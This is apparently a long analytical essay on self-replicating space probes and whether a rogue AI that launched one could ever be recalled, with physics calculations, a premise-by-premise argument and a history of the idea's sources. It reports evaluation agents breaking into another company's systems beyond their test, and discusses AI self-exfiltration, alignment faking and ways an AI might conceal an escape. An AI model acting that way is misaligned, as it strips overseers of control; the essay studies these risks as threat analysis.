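| 80 percent | 762 million |
| 99 percent | 4.1 billion |

The fastest probes are about twice as fast as the slowest but reach about 35 times as many galaxies. If space weren't expanding, doubling the speed would increase the volume reached only about eightfold. Because the expansion is accelerating, distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for any probe to catch, and slow probes miss many more of them.

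The weakest part of the plan is the 30-gram replicator. Freitas's SEED weighs 443 tonnes, about 15 million times as much, and even that relies on optimistic assumptions about robots. An acorn shows that something light can grow into something large by using local materials, but it doesn't build solar collectors. If the replicator weighed 30 kilograms, the launches would take about 1,000 times the energy, or 250 days of sunlight, which a star could still supply. The energy calculation doesn't show whether a replicator could achieve closure at such weights.

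Bostrom gives similar figures in a box in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these ideas to a wide audience. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about $6 \times 10^{18}$ stars, and probes travelling at 99 percent could reach about $2 \times 10^{20}$. Dividing these figures by Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers of galaxies gives about 50 billion stars per galaxy in both cases, so the two calculations agree.

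He then converts stars into people. If one star in ten had a habitable planet, and each planet supported a billion people for a billion years with lifetimes of a century, the faster probes would make room for

$$2 \times 10^{20} \times 0.1 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{7} = 2 \times 10^{35}$$

human lives, where $10^7$ is the number of centuries in a billion years. Here the probes are a way of measuring what humanity could gain. They would be equally useful to people with a wonderful plan for the universe and to a machine that wanted it for calculating pi. That is much of the reason Bostrom thinks it matters so much which of them is in charge.

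In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a helpful use for the probe. As *More Recent Developments* summarizes his scenario, people stay at home while probes travel to another planet and prepare it. The probes then set up a superintelligent AI there, perhaps using information sent from home, and the AI builds human beings, as embryos or even as adults. The summary calls this an idea at the very limits of credibility. The scenario might still appeal to makers who care about control, because if the probe has to receive its AI by radio, they can change their minds while the probe is traveling, which they couldn't do if it carried everything with it.

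In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have goals nobody intended and would kill everyone in pursuing them. In the story that illustrates this, the AI eventually uses up the Earth and, with no humans left to recall its probes, sends them to other stars, where they may destroy alien life too.

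If self-replicating probes turned out to be impossible, the danger Sagan and Newman feared would not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to change the end of their story, but not their argument about human extinction.

| Work | What the probe does | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Newman, 1983 | Copies itself until it has consumed the Galaxy | The probe |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Spends everything it finds on more probes | Competition between replicators |
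| Bostrom, 2012 | Gathers resources for a superintelligence | The superintelligence's goals |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Prepares a planet for people | None in this scenario |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Spreads the AI's work after humanity is dead | The AI |

### Does a hostile AI explain the silence?

If superintelligence tends to kill its makers, that might seem to explain why we hear from no other civilizations. Bostrom had used Hanson's idea of the Great Filter, an extremely improbable step somewhere between a lifeless Earth-like planet and a civilization that colonizes space in ways we could detect. An AI catastrophe that happened to nearly every civilization would be an obvious candidate for the filter.

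Katja Grace, who later founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in a 2010 post called "Light Cone Eating AI Explosions Are Not Filters" that an AI that destroys its makers and then spreads through space has passed the Great Filter. The filter is whatever prevents visible colonization, regardless of who would do the colonizing. The instrumental reasons that make a superintelligence dangerous to its makers also make it likely to expand. Such an AI therefore explains the absence of visible alien civilizations less well than nuclear war, which leaves nobody to colonize space.

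Let $h$ be the fraction of civilizations that lose everything to a hostile AI, $s$ the fraction of those AIs that go on to spread visibly, and $a$ the fraction of the remaining civilizations that spread visibly themselves. The chance that a civilization leads to a visible expansion is

$$p = (1-h)\,a + h\,s.$$

If $s$ equals $a$, then $p$ equals $a$ whatever the value of $h$, so we can't infer from the silence how often AIs kill their makers. If $s$ is larger than $a$, hostile AI makes the silence harder to explain. Hostile AI helps explain the silence only if $s$ is smaller than $a$, and it can explain the silence by itself only if $s$ is far smaller. Suppose 99 percent of civilizations fall to an AI, only 1 percent of those AIs spread, and half of the surviving civilizations do. Then $p$ is about 1.5 percent. With 1,000 civilizations close enough for us to notice, we would expect about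 15 visible expansions, and the chance of seeing none is about three in ten million.

Very fast expansion complicates this, because we might not see it coming. Light from an expansion $d$ light-years away reaches us after $d$ years, and probes moving at a fraction $v$ of the speed of light arrive after $d/v$ years. The time between the first sign and the arrival is therefore

$$d\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right).$$

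An expansion that starts a million light-years away would be visible for a million years before its probes reached us if they travelled at half the speed of light, but for only about 10,000 years if they travelled at 99 percent. Observers are unlikely to be alive during so short an interval, and there may be none left after the probes arrive. Hanson and three colleagues built a detailed model on this effect in 2021. Because of this effect, an empty sky is weak evidence against very fast expansions in remote galaxies. It is still good evidence that no expansion began in our own Galaxy long ago, since the Earth is still here.

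The radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposed the opposite in a 2024 paper that asks whether AI is the Great Filter. He argues that AI advances much faster than the ability to settle other planets, so a civilization develops superintelligence while still confined to one world. He suggests that technical civilizations typically last less than 200 years, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing. If one civilization arose in the Galaxy every century and lasted 200 years, there would be only about two at any time.

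This works fairly well for radio, because a transmitter falls silent when its owners die, but much less well for probes. If one civilization arose per century, there would have been 100 million in ten billion years. If even one in a million of them had produced an AI that survived and spread, there would have been 100 expansions in our Galaxy. Garrett's argument therefore requires almost every AI to perish with its makers or stay quietly at home.

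The first is possible if the disaster comes before superintelligence, for instance in a war fought with automated weapons. But then the AI plays much the same part as nuclear weapons do in older explanations, with no hostile superintelligence involved. As for staying quiet, Bostrom admits that his argument for expansion becomes much less clear when a superintelligence suspects that others as powerful may exist. It might hide from them, or keep its growth small enough to escape notice. One AI might well do this, but for all of them to do so would require the same uniformity that Brin doubted in biological species.

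Garrett recommends regulating AI quickly and settling other planets as insurance. A second planet would help in a war or plague confined to the first, but a superintelligence able to build interstellar probes could presumably also reach Mars.

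## Could a rogue AI's departure be undone? The argument premise by premise

People could follow a hostile AI to Mars, but a probe on its way to another star would be much harder to reach. This is why some people think nobody could ever recall an AI that had left Earth. Few writers have set out this argument in full. Those who came closest in 2025 and 2026 were mostly worried about human colonies that go wrong when too far away to govern.

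The nearest equivalent is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and they might then decide that it didn't concern them. Forethought concludes that people have to prevent such violations, "since we can't punish them ex post", and wants every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent guard. The idea comes from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Both works are about keeping order among colonies rather than dealing with an escaped AI.

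In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone lists self-replicating machines and superintelligence among the things that could destroy a civilization spread across a galaxy. Stone's best guess is that the machines would have a 75 percent chance of destroying it if somebody released them, and that a superintelligence would have an 80 percent chance. Because a single mission might start an expansion that continues on its own, Stone wants to ban interstellar travel until someone has worked out how to govern it.

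*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* deals more directly with a misaligned AI in space. It suggests a "Plan B" for AI safety: developers would give early AI systems a preference against colonizing space, in case other safety efforts fail. The plan assumes that the time to act is before the AI leaves, but the paper doesn't explain why acting later would be hopeless.

The full argument needs five premises:

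1. The AI can launch a probe before anyone stops it.
2. The probe can rebuild an industry at another star, and then the AI itself.
3. The AI's goals survive the copying.
4. No pursuer can stop the probe in time.
5. Nothing that happens later can correct it.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it can be unlikely even if each premise sounds likely. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about a 17 percent chance.

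### Getting away

The first premise goes back to Wiener, who warned that a machine can act faster than people can correct it, and to the NASA team, which worried that a machine might defeat its own off switch. Both warnings give some reason to think that an AI could evade control for a while, but neither bears on whether it could build a starship in that time.

The recent evidence is about digital escape. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the abilities an AI would need to copy itself: getting money and computers, obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing itself elsewhere and staying there. In results published in 2025, the best models could do many of these things separately but didn't seem able to complete the whole process. AI has improved considerably since, so those results probably understate what models can do in late 2026.

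In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found about a week later that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

This lends some support to the first premise, because the agents did damage outside their test before their developer knew what was happening. But they ran on computers that people could switch off, and there is no sign that they were trying to leave Earth. A week is plenty of time for an AI to copy itself to another data centre, but probably far too little to build and launch an interstellar probe.

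| | Digital escape | Interstellar escape |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI has to obtain | Computers, passwords and money | A launcher, a great deal of energy and a replicator with complete closure |
| Who keeps its hardware working | People, perhaps without knowing it | Its own machines |
| How long a stop order takes to arrive | Seconds | Years |
| How people might end it | Delete the copies, or cut off power and networks | Overtake the probe, or defeat it where it lands |
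| Evidence so far | Tests and real incidents | None |

Hacking satellites would do little to help an AI reach other stars. *AI takeover using space assets* examines what a superintelligence could do with control of several hundred of the roughly 15,800 satellites active in May 2026. The AI could ground flights, disrupt phone networks and gather material for blackmail. But the post concludes that it couldn't take over the world this way, because most systems on the ground have backups that would come online within hours to weeks. Communications and observation satellites also can't mine, refine or build anything.

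#### The energy for a launch

The energy needed to bring a mass $m$ up to speed $v$ is at least

$$E = (\gamma - 1)\,mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For one kilogram at 1 percent of the speed of light, that is about $4.5 \times 10^{12}$ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in 75 minutes. At half the speed of light the same kilogram takes the power station five months, and at 99 percent it takes 17 years. These figures assume a perfectly efficient launcher and leave out the fuel the probe needs to slow down.

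An AI could perhaps hide the energy it used to launch a slow, one-kilogram probe, but it could hardly hide the energy needed for a payload as heavy as Freitas's SEED. Getting SEED to half the speed of light in one year would take about ten times as much power as humanity uses today. If the AI began with one gigawatt and doubled its industry every six months, it would need almost nine years to reach that level.

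Such rapid growth may be possible. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI and robots can do nearly all the work that people do, factories could build more factories without waiting for human labour, and output might double every few years or even months. But people would probably notice if a rogue AI built an industry several times the size of theirs. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* divides the contest for the future into competition on Earth, then for the solar system, then for other stars. A rogue AI with a heavy payload would probably have to compete successfully in the first two stages before it could begin the third.

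A rogue AI could leave more easily if people sent it. People who build a self-replicating probe will have to put a capable AI on board. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a misaligned AI might pretend to be aligned during training and reveal its real goals only when it was harder to stop. If such an AI were chosen to run an interstellar mission, it wouldn't need a secret launcher, and its makers might not realize for decades that anything had gone wrong. This seems the most plausible version of the first premise, but also the easiest to prevent, because people can decide not to launch the probe.

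### What the probe would have to carry

The second premise depends more than the others on the history of self-replicating machines. It draws on von Neumann's proof, Freitas's design, and Armstrong and Sandberg's very light payload. The proof supports the premise only in principle, because von Neumann took the parts as given. The design and the payload rely on technology that nobody has.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also relies on a light payload. It predicts that the first missions will carry only enough information and machinery to grow a new civilization, and calculates that launching 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99 percent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. The formula above gives about 14 seconds of the Sun's output. As with Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator, it remains unclear what such a light probe could build when it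 arrived.

Carrying the AI's weights would be easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That is about as much as one of REPRO's Caches holds, and it fits on a memory card. But running the model would take a large number of advanced chips, which are among the hardest things for a self-sufficient factory to make.

The probe would therefore probably arrive with a simpler AI that could run on its onboard computers. This AI would have to find ore, build refineries and power plants, and eventually make chips good enough to run the full version. Until then, it would be much less capable than the superintelligence that sent it. If it got stuck, the superintelligence would be several light-years away and perhaps no longer running.

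Tegmark's idea of sending an AI by radio doesn't suit a fugitive one, because someone at home would have to keep the AI and a powerful transmitter running until the probe was ready to receive it.

Engineers have made more progress with computing in space than with manufacturing there. A blog post, *The Rise of Silicon Explorers* (2026), describes two projects. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation began in May 2025 with 12 satellites and is supposed to grow to 2,800. Google's Project Suncatcher would connect solar-powered satellites carrying its AI chips, with the first prototypes due in early 2027. According to GCSP's *OuterSpace and AI*, the attraction of orbital data centres is nearly continuous sunlight.

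An AI running on these satellites would be out of reach of the police but would still depend on people for every replacement chip. If deliveries stopped, it would last only as long as its hardware. A self-replicating factory would end this dependence, but work on one is at a much earlier stage. Ellery, whose group is developing some of the components, thinks self-replication would give people enormous leverage in building industry in space, and he wants them to develop space technology urgently. If he succeeds, he will also remove one of the main obstacles to interstellar escape.

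### Whether the goals would survive

The third premise draws on Bostrom's claim that many intelligent agents would try to keep their goals unchanged. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people could store and copy their key texts unchanged, and suggests that a regime might preserve its values even more reliably by copying an AI that held them. A rogue AI could likewise preserve its own goals by copying itself, using a checksum to catch copying errors.

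Copying a text exactly doesn't guarantee that everyone will keep reading it the same way. Christians have split into many churches that use much the same scriptures. An AI can copy the reader along with the text, which helps, but the reader will probably keep learning after it arrives and could come to read the text differently.

*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* argues on similar grounds that an AI couldn't keep itself uniform as it spread. Information travels no faster than light, so distant copies would know different things. To prevent this completely, the copies would have to ignore their surroundings, but they can't reproduce without adapting to the energy and materials around them. It concludes that an AI determined not to evolve would have to stay at home.

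It doesn't follow from the speed of light alone that the copies' goals would diverge. Two geologists on different continents learn different things about the rocks around them, but they can both go on looking for copper. Distance would make the copies' goals diverge only if learning about local conditions also changed what they wanted. That might happen, and over millions of years even a small tendency of this kind would matter.

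An AI could also leave the expansion to machines that never change. In a comment on Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), a user called turchin suggests that an AI might create self-replicating probes that don't evolve, and that these would continue "to eat" the universe after the AI had broken down. Such inflexible probes might have trouble in an unfamiliar solar system, but they wouldn't develop new goals.

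The claim that nobody could recall the AI doesn't depend on the third premise, because people on Earth couldn't recall the probes even if their goals changed on the way. In the example where each premise has a 70 percent chance of being true, dropping this one raises the combined probability from 17 percent to 24 percent. The premise matters more for what the probes would do, since changed goals might make them harmless, or dangerous in a different way.

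An AI that expected its copies to turn into rivals might prefer not to launch any. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses the related objection that a rational AI might consider expansion wasteful. It replies that a small probe carrying archives, instruments and the means to repair itself is more like a backup than an empire, and would make sense for many goals that involve survival or knowledge. A rogue AI that expected people to delete it would have an unusually strong reason to want a backup. But a backup doesn't have to multiply, so the probe could be impossible to recall and still threaten no one.

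### The pursuit

The fourth premise draws on the very fast probes that Armstrong and Sandberg described. If such a probe left tomorrow, nothing that exists today could catch it, but people might later launch pursuers by the same method.

Suppose a probe leaves at speed $v$, and a pursuer follows $L$ years later at a higher speed $w$. The pursuer draws level after $t$ years, when both have covered the same distance:

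$$wt = v(t + L), \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{vL}{w - v}.$$

If the probe travels at half the speed of light and has a ten-year lead, a pursuer at 90 percent of light speed overtakes it 12.5 years after setting off, 11.25 light-years from Earth. The nearest star is about 4.25 light-years away, and the probe travels that far in 8.5 years, before the pursuer sets off.

| Speed of the probe, as a fraction of light speed | Speed of the pursuer | Years to overtake a ten-year lead | Distance from Earth in light-years |
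|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 1 (a beam of light) | 990 | 990 |

The closer a probe's speed is to the speed of light, the less a pursuer can outpace it. Even a radio signal sent ten years after a probe leaves at 99 percent of the speed of light would take 990 years to reach it. The fourth premise nearly follows from physics for such a probe, but it is probably false for a slow one.

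If the half-speed probe stops at the nearest star, the pursuer arrives about six years after it. How much that delay matters depends on how quickly the probe's factory grows. If the factory starts work immediately and doubles every year, there will be about 75 factories when the pursuer arrives. At the slower growth rate of Freitas's SEED, the probe will have added only about 9 percent to its original equipment.

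#### Finding and hitting the probe

The calculation assumes that the pursuer knows where the probe is. A small, cold object coasting between the stars gives off hardly any light. At a distance of 11.25 light-years, a pursuer whose estimate of the probe's direction is wrong by one arcsecond (1/3600 of a degree) will miss it by about 500 million kilometres, more than three times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Seeing the launch would help, although the probe could still change course afterwards.

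Destroying the probe would be fairly easy by comparison. A pursuer travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light would approach a probe travelling at 50 percent with a relative speed of about 73 percent, so one gram of material would hit the probe with the energy of roughly 10,000 tonnes of TNT. The pursuer would have to match the probe's speed to capture or reprogram it, but people who only wanted to stop it could release a cloud of gravel in its path, if they knew the path well enough.

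#### A slow escape

The first interstellar missions may be very slow. *How AI plotted an interstellar journey to Alpha Centauri* reports that the nonprofit Fermi Explorer Mission hopes to launch a spacecraft to the nearest star system by the end of 2029, on a journey that could take up to 80,000 years. A pursuer launched 1,000 years later at a tenth of the speed of light could overtake it in about six and a half months.

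Stone makes a similar point about human settlers. A mission launched in the next couple of decades would be slow enough for later, better spacecraft to catch, and its crew probably wouldn't hurry on to the next star. People could therefore send a second mission to invite them to accept a common system of government. Stone thinks this would probably work, though the settlers might by then be able to defend themselves. A rogue AI would be much less likely to stay in one place long enough for a second mission to reach it.

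This makes it hard for the first, second and fourth premises all to be true. A slow, light probe is the easiest to launch before anyone notices but also the easiest to overtake. A fast, heavy one needs an enormous launcher that people might see and destroy. A fast, light probe avoids both problems, but its payload has to rebuild an industry from perhaps a kilogram of equipment. The conflict is less serious for an AI that its makers sent on purpose, because it could use a large launcher openly.

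### After it arrives

The fifth premise is that people could not correct the AI at its destination. Like the first, it draws on the NASA team's worry about the off switch. Tipler expected probes to keep accepting new plans from home, but a rogue AI would presumably ignore instructions it didn't like.

Force might also fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that star systems are easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled one first might keep it indefinitely. Stone expects attackers to have the advantage in the long run, because destruction tends to be easier than defence. For example, nuclear weapons could destroy in an hour a country that took centuries to build.

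Neither view makes the outcome as one-sided as the fifth premise suggests. If defence is easier, people may be unable to remove the AI from its star, but it will have just as much trouble taking theirs. If attack is easier, people have some chance of destroying the AI, though it may destroy them first. A newly landed probe would also need time to build weapons before it could defend its star system, and until then even a late pursuer might have the advantage.

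Forethought thinks a single rogue system could do enormous harm even if defence is easier than attack. One speculative possibility is vacuum decay, a change in the structure of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone puts the chance that physics allows this at 50 percent. If an AI could trigger it, keeping the AI at one star wouldn't protect anyone permanently.

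That is why Forethought wants the guard to travel with the probe. The guard, or "nightwatchman", would be more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would inspect large industrial sites and computers, stop anyone from building weapons that could destroy the galaxy, and let no further probe leave without a copy of the guard. It would also accept changes to its rules from legitimate authorities elsewhere. Forethought considers proof that the guard would enforce only its narrow rules essential, and says it would probably oppose the plan without that proof.

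The nightwatchman addresses the case in which people knowingly send a misaligned colony ship or AI under supervision, but not the case of an AI that launches itself, which wouldn't install a guard. It also requires a perfect solution to the original control problem. Forethought acknowledges that if every guard had the same bug, all the colonies would be in danger at once. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. A faulty guard would be the most dangerous kind of runaway probe, because its designers would have made sure that nobody in its star system could overpower it.

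Distance can also protect people. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* points out that if humanity's own probes were moving apart in all directions at nearly the speed of light, no single catastrophe could reach all of them. A rogue AI could not catch the farthest ones, for the same reason people could not catch the AI's probes.

### Who would be left to chase it

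Some writers think control would be permanently lost before any probe left Earth. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that activating a superintelligence before solving the problem of aligning it would be irreversible, and that people could never regain control of the AI or change its goals. If so, its later departure into space would make no difference to the people it had already defeated, though it might matter a great deal to anyone living elsewhere.

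The launch does matter to people on Earth if they would otherwise have won. Suppose they detect a rogue AI, shut down its data centres and discover that one probe has got away. They have the resources of the solar system, and perhaps AI systems that do what they are told, while the escaped AI has only what fits in a probe. *Space races: settling the universe fast* considers two groups from the same species that race to settle the universe and can see what each other is doing, and finds that the group with more resources completely pre-empts the other. An escaped AI that hid its movements would have a better chance, but the people on Earth would still start with an enormous advantage.

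People might be able to contain the probe without finding it. If it left ten years before its pursuers and travelled at half the speed of light while they travelled at 90 percent, it would reach only places within 11.25 light-years before they could. About a dozen star systems are that close to the Sun. If people sent their own probes to all the stars just beyond that distance, those probes would arrive first and could fortify the stars before the runaway probe came. With the same lead, a probe travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light, pursued at 99 percent, could be first to everything within 99 light-years, which includes thousands of stars.

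This plan would fail if the escaped AI built faster probes at its first stop before the defenders were in place. It might also fail if people noticed the escape too late, and a ten-year lead may be optimistic for an AI that had concealed its departure. If the plan worked, people still couldn't recall the AI, but they could confine it to the few stars it controlled. The loss would still be irreversible in the strict sense, but much less of the Galaxy would be at stake.

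As with the NASA team's predator machines, people might end up with a second population of replicators to control. They would have to decide whether one escaped probe was dangerous enough to justify launching dozens or thousands more.

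## Did the image shape the argument? Evidence of influence and the charge of science fiction

Saberhagen wrote about berserkers crossing the Galaxy beyond anyone's control almost fifty years before Bostrom described a superintelligence sending out probes. Some critics conclude that the fear of escaping AI is science fiction presented as scholarship. The order of publication can't settle whether they are right, because people often reach similar ideas independently. The answer also depends on what kind of influence the critics mean.

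### Three kinds of influence

The plainest kind of influence is *citation*, in which a later text names an earlier one. The evidence is the entry in the reference list and the sentence it supports. An author might cite Freitas for the mass of a starship without using his work on losing control of one.

*Borrowed structure* means that a later argument uses the same premises as an earlier one without citing it. To show this, we need to know that the later author could have seen the earlier work, and that the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. The strength of a resemblance as evidence is the ratio

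$$\frac{P(\text{resemblance} \mid \text{borrowing})}{P(\text{resemblance} \mid \text{independent invention})}.$$

If two writers both say that machines which copy themselves can become numerous, the resemblance is almost no evidence that one borrowed from the other, because almost anyone who thought about such machines would say so. A shared oddity can be much stronger evidence. If half of all borrowers would pick it up but only one independent thinker in fifty would hit on it, it is 25 times as likely to appear through borrowing, and someone who started with even odds should be about 96 percent confident of borrowing. Some mapmakers use the same principle when they draw a street that doesn't exist to catch people who copy their maps.

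*Framing* is influence through shared words and pictures, such as "escape" and "rogue". Although it is the easiest kind of influence to suspect, it is the hardest to prove, because one must show both that the words came from the stories and that they change what people conclude. A good test would give two groups the same argument, one with the words "the AI escapes" and the other with "the AI runs on computers its developer doesn't control", and compare their estimates of the danger. Shared vocabulary alone is weak evidence, since Wiener was already using "escape" for checkers programs in 1960 and people called elephants rogues long before computers existed.

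### The citation trail

The table shows whether the main texts on AI risk cite each of six authors from the history of the runaway probe. "Too early" means the relevant work didn't exist yet, and a question mark means the answer is unsettled.

| Text | Von Neumann | Freitas | Tipler | Sagan and Newman | Drexler | Saberhagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | On game theory only | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |
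| Good, 1965 | ? | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early | ? |
| Moravec, 1988 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Bostrom, 2002 | On nuclear war only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Bostrom, 2012 | Only in the name "von Neumann probe" | No | No | No | No | No |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013; Bostrom, 2014; Tegmark, 2017; Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

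The 2002 row is the most informative because Bostrom knew the literature on probes and had the opportunity to use it in his argument about AI. He cites Freitas's paper on REPRO for the claim that selection would favor replicators that spend everything on more probes. He cites Tipler's work for the claim that we are unlikely to meet aliens soon, and Drexler's books for the passages on nanotechnology. His source for the warning that a race to colonize space might be impossible to halt is Alexander Chislenko's essay "Networking in the Mind Age".

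His entry on badly programmed superintelligence cites different sources, including Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and Yudkowsky. It cites none of the six authors in the table, so the argument about AI didn't yet rest on the literature about probes.

Academics rarely cite adventure stories, so Saberhagen's absence from that paper is weak evidence that the berserker didn't influence Bostrom. It is slightly stronger evidence because Bostrom did cite other fiction there: the film *Dr. Strangelove*, Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He could still have learned of the berserker indirectly, because he also cites Brin's survey, which discusses deadly probes.

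### The case for influence

The best evidence that Bostrom borrowed the image is the misleading name he used for it. In 2012 he wrote that a superintelligence would want "von Neumann probes", a term that probably began with Tipler. Somebody who had thought of the machines independently would be unlikely to have chosen the same name. Bostrom had also cited Tipler and Freitas ten years earlier, so the probe in his argument almost certainly came from the debate about extraterrestrials. He may also have taken Tipler's premise that one successful launch is enough from that debate, although the premise follows easily once a machine can copy itself.

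This influence came from engineers and physicists, but fiction may have shaped the argument too, and some of the evidence comes from AI-risk writers themselves. Good remarked that people seldom discussed ultraintelligent machines outside science fiction, then added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job.

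Muehlhauser (2012), a timeline of ideas about AI risk, credits Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) with an early version of the problem of giving machines the right goals. Williamson's machines have orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They follow the last order so thoroughly that they interfere in every detail of life and lobotomize anyone who resists. The same timeline lists von Neumann's 1948 lecture as a precursor of the intelligence explosion.

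Machines that design their own successors also appeared in fiction before Good wrote about them. *The Next Evolution* cites early stories about them by S. Fowler Wright and John W. Campbell, and describes today's debate about AI as continuing a very old conversation. It reports no known serious scientific investigation of self-designing machines, so for a long time almost only novelists wrote about the subject.

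A timeline shows who said something first, but not who learned it from whom. Good's remark is better evidence of influence because he says he had met the idea in fiction. But the stories with the strongest claim to have influenced AI-risk writing are about over-obedient servants and machines that improve themselves, and they would count as influences even if nobody had written about berserkers.

### The case for independent invention

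Respected scientists took the fear of thinking machines seriously before the first berserker story appeared in January 1963. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines might think more intelligently than we do. Turing added that even if people kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", our species should feel greatly humbled. He was therefore discussing the off switch 29 years before the NASA team wrote about unpluggability.

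Wiener made an argument about goals that doesn't depend on spacecraft or reproduction. He imagined a military machine that learns when to "push the button" by playing war games, since nobody could let it learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. This could happen without hostility or malfunction, because the machine would be following what it learned from the game, and people may find out too late to intervene.

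Wiener also argued that it is contradictory to want a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and completely obedient. A clever Greek philosopher enslaved in a Roman household, he thought, must often have ended up directing his master, and we come closer to the same situation as machines become more capable. This analogy with people shows at most that intelligence and obedience can conflict. An AI might be built with no interests of its own, and it would then have less reason than the philosopher to take over.

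Good's reasoning began with engineering. Good (1962) suggested that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one equal to a human baby at many times the expense, and then, for a little more, one equal to the baby Newton. They could teach that machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, after which science would develop explosively. He had made a similar argument in 1959. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a critical blog post that quotes Good's note on the dates, his better-known paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the first draft in April 1963. He could have read "Fortress Ship" while drafting it, but he had already published the main idea.

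Wiener's writing counts against the claim that the argument had an origin entirely free of stories. He takes Samuel Butler's predictions seriously, and he illustrates the danger of machines that follow instructions literally with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a genie from the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". In Jacobs's story, a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum from a factory as consolation after its machinery kills his son.

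Still, Wiener supports his warning with an argument that doesn't depend on the monkey's paw or the other two stories. He says that when two very different agents work together and one has only an incomplete account of the purpose, the results will probably disappoint. The evidence therefore fits two separate origins quite well, in which the fear of wrong goals came from Wiener and Good, and the probe was added later as a way for a machine with wrong goals to reach the stars.

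### What would be missing without the berserkers?

If Frederik Pohl had rejected "Fortress Ship" in 1962 and Saberhagen had given up on the idea, Brin would have needed another comparison for his deadly probes. He could have used the similar machine in Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948). Brin's hypothesis requires only that one species be hostile or careless enough to release such probes.

Sagan and Newman's argument doesn't depend on the berserkers either, because their fear rests on mutation and exponential growth. Scientists were also worrying about technology that spread without purpose well before the dispute with Tipler. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* quotes Freeman Dyson writing in 1964 about a "cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" that astronomers ought to be able to observe. Freitas attributed a similar phrase to Dyson in 1980, which may have come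 from this passage.

The claim that nobody could recall an escaped AI also survives, because each of its five premises has a source, or at least a possible defense, in engineering, physics or reasoning about goals. Removing von Neumann's work would weaken the claim more, because the premise that a probe could rebuild an industry would lose its theoretical support. Without Wiener's and Bostrom's reasoning about goals, we would have little reason to expect the AI to go anywhere.

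Saberhagen's berserkers are ordered to destroy all life, but the argument about AI does not depend on such a motive. Someone who learned about the danger from his stories would look for signs of hatred and might be reassured to find none.

This test can show that an argument doesn't logically depend on a story, but it can't show that anyone would have made the argument without the story. Science fiction may have persuaded some people to devote their careers to AI risk who would otherwise have studied something else, and a reference list would rarely reveal this influence.

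The general public had plenty of other frightening machines to think about. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, introduced fears about computers with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Berserkers had been in print for over a year, but Burck's readers didn't need them to imagine dangerous machines. If stories did frame the public debate, they were mostly older ones in which a creation turns on its creator at home.

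### Warnings from inside the field

AI-risk writers noticed fairly early that stories could mislead them. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that if films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that make good entertainment. He called this error *good-story bias*. Audiences often see heroes fight off monsters or robot soldiers, but they rarely see humanity go extinct without warning because that would be dull to watch, even though it might be much more likely.

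Bostrom's remedy for good-story bias is to give more credence to boring scenarios and less to dramatic ones. If familiarity triples how likely a dramatic disaster feels relative to a dull one, someone who feels that the two are equally likely should conclude that the dull one is three times as likely. But nobody has established how large the factor is, or even that it is the same for different people. Bostrom called the psychology of risk perception "messy" and found the evidence on related biases ambiguous, so good-story bias was a plausible suggestion rather than an experimental finding.

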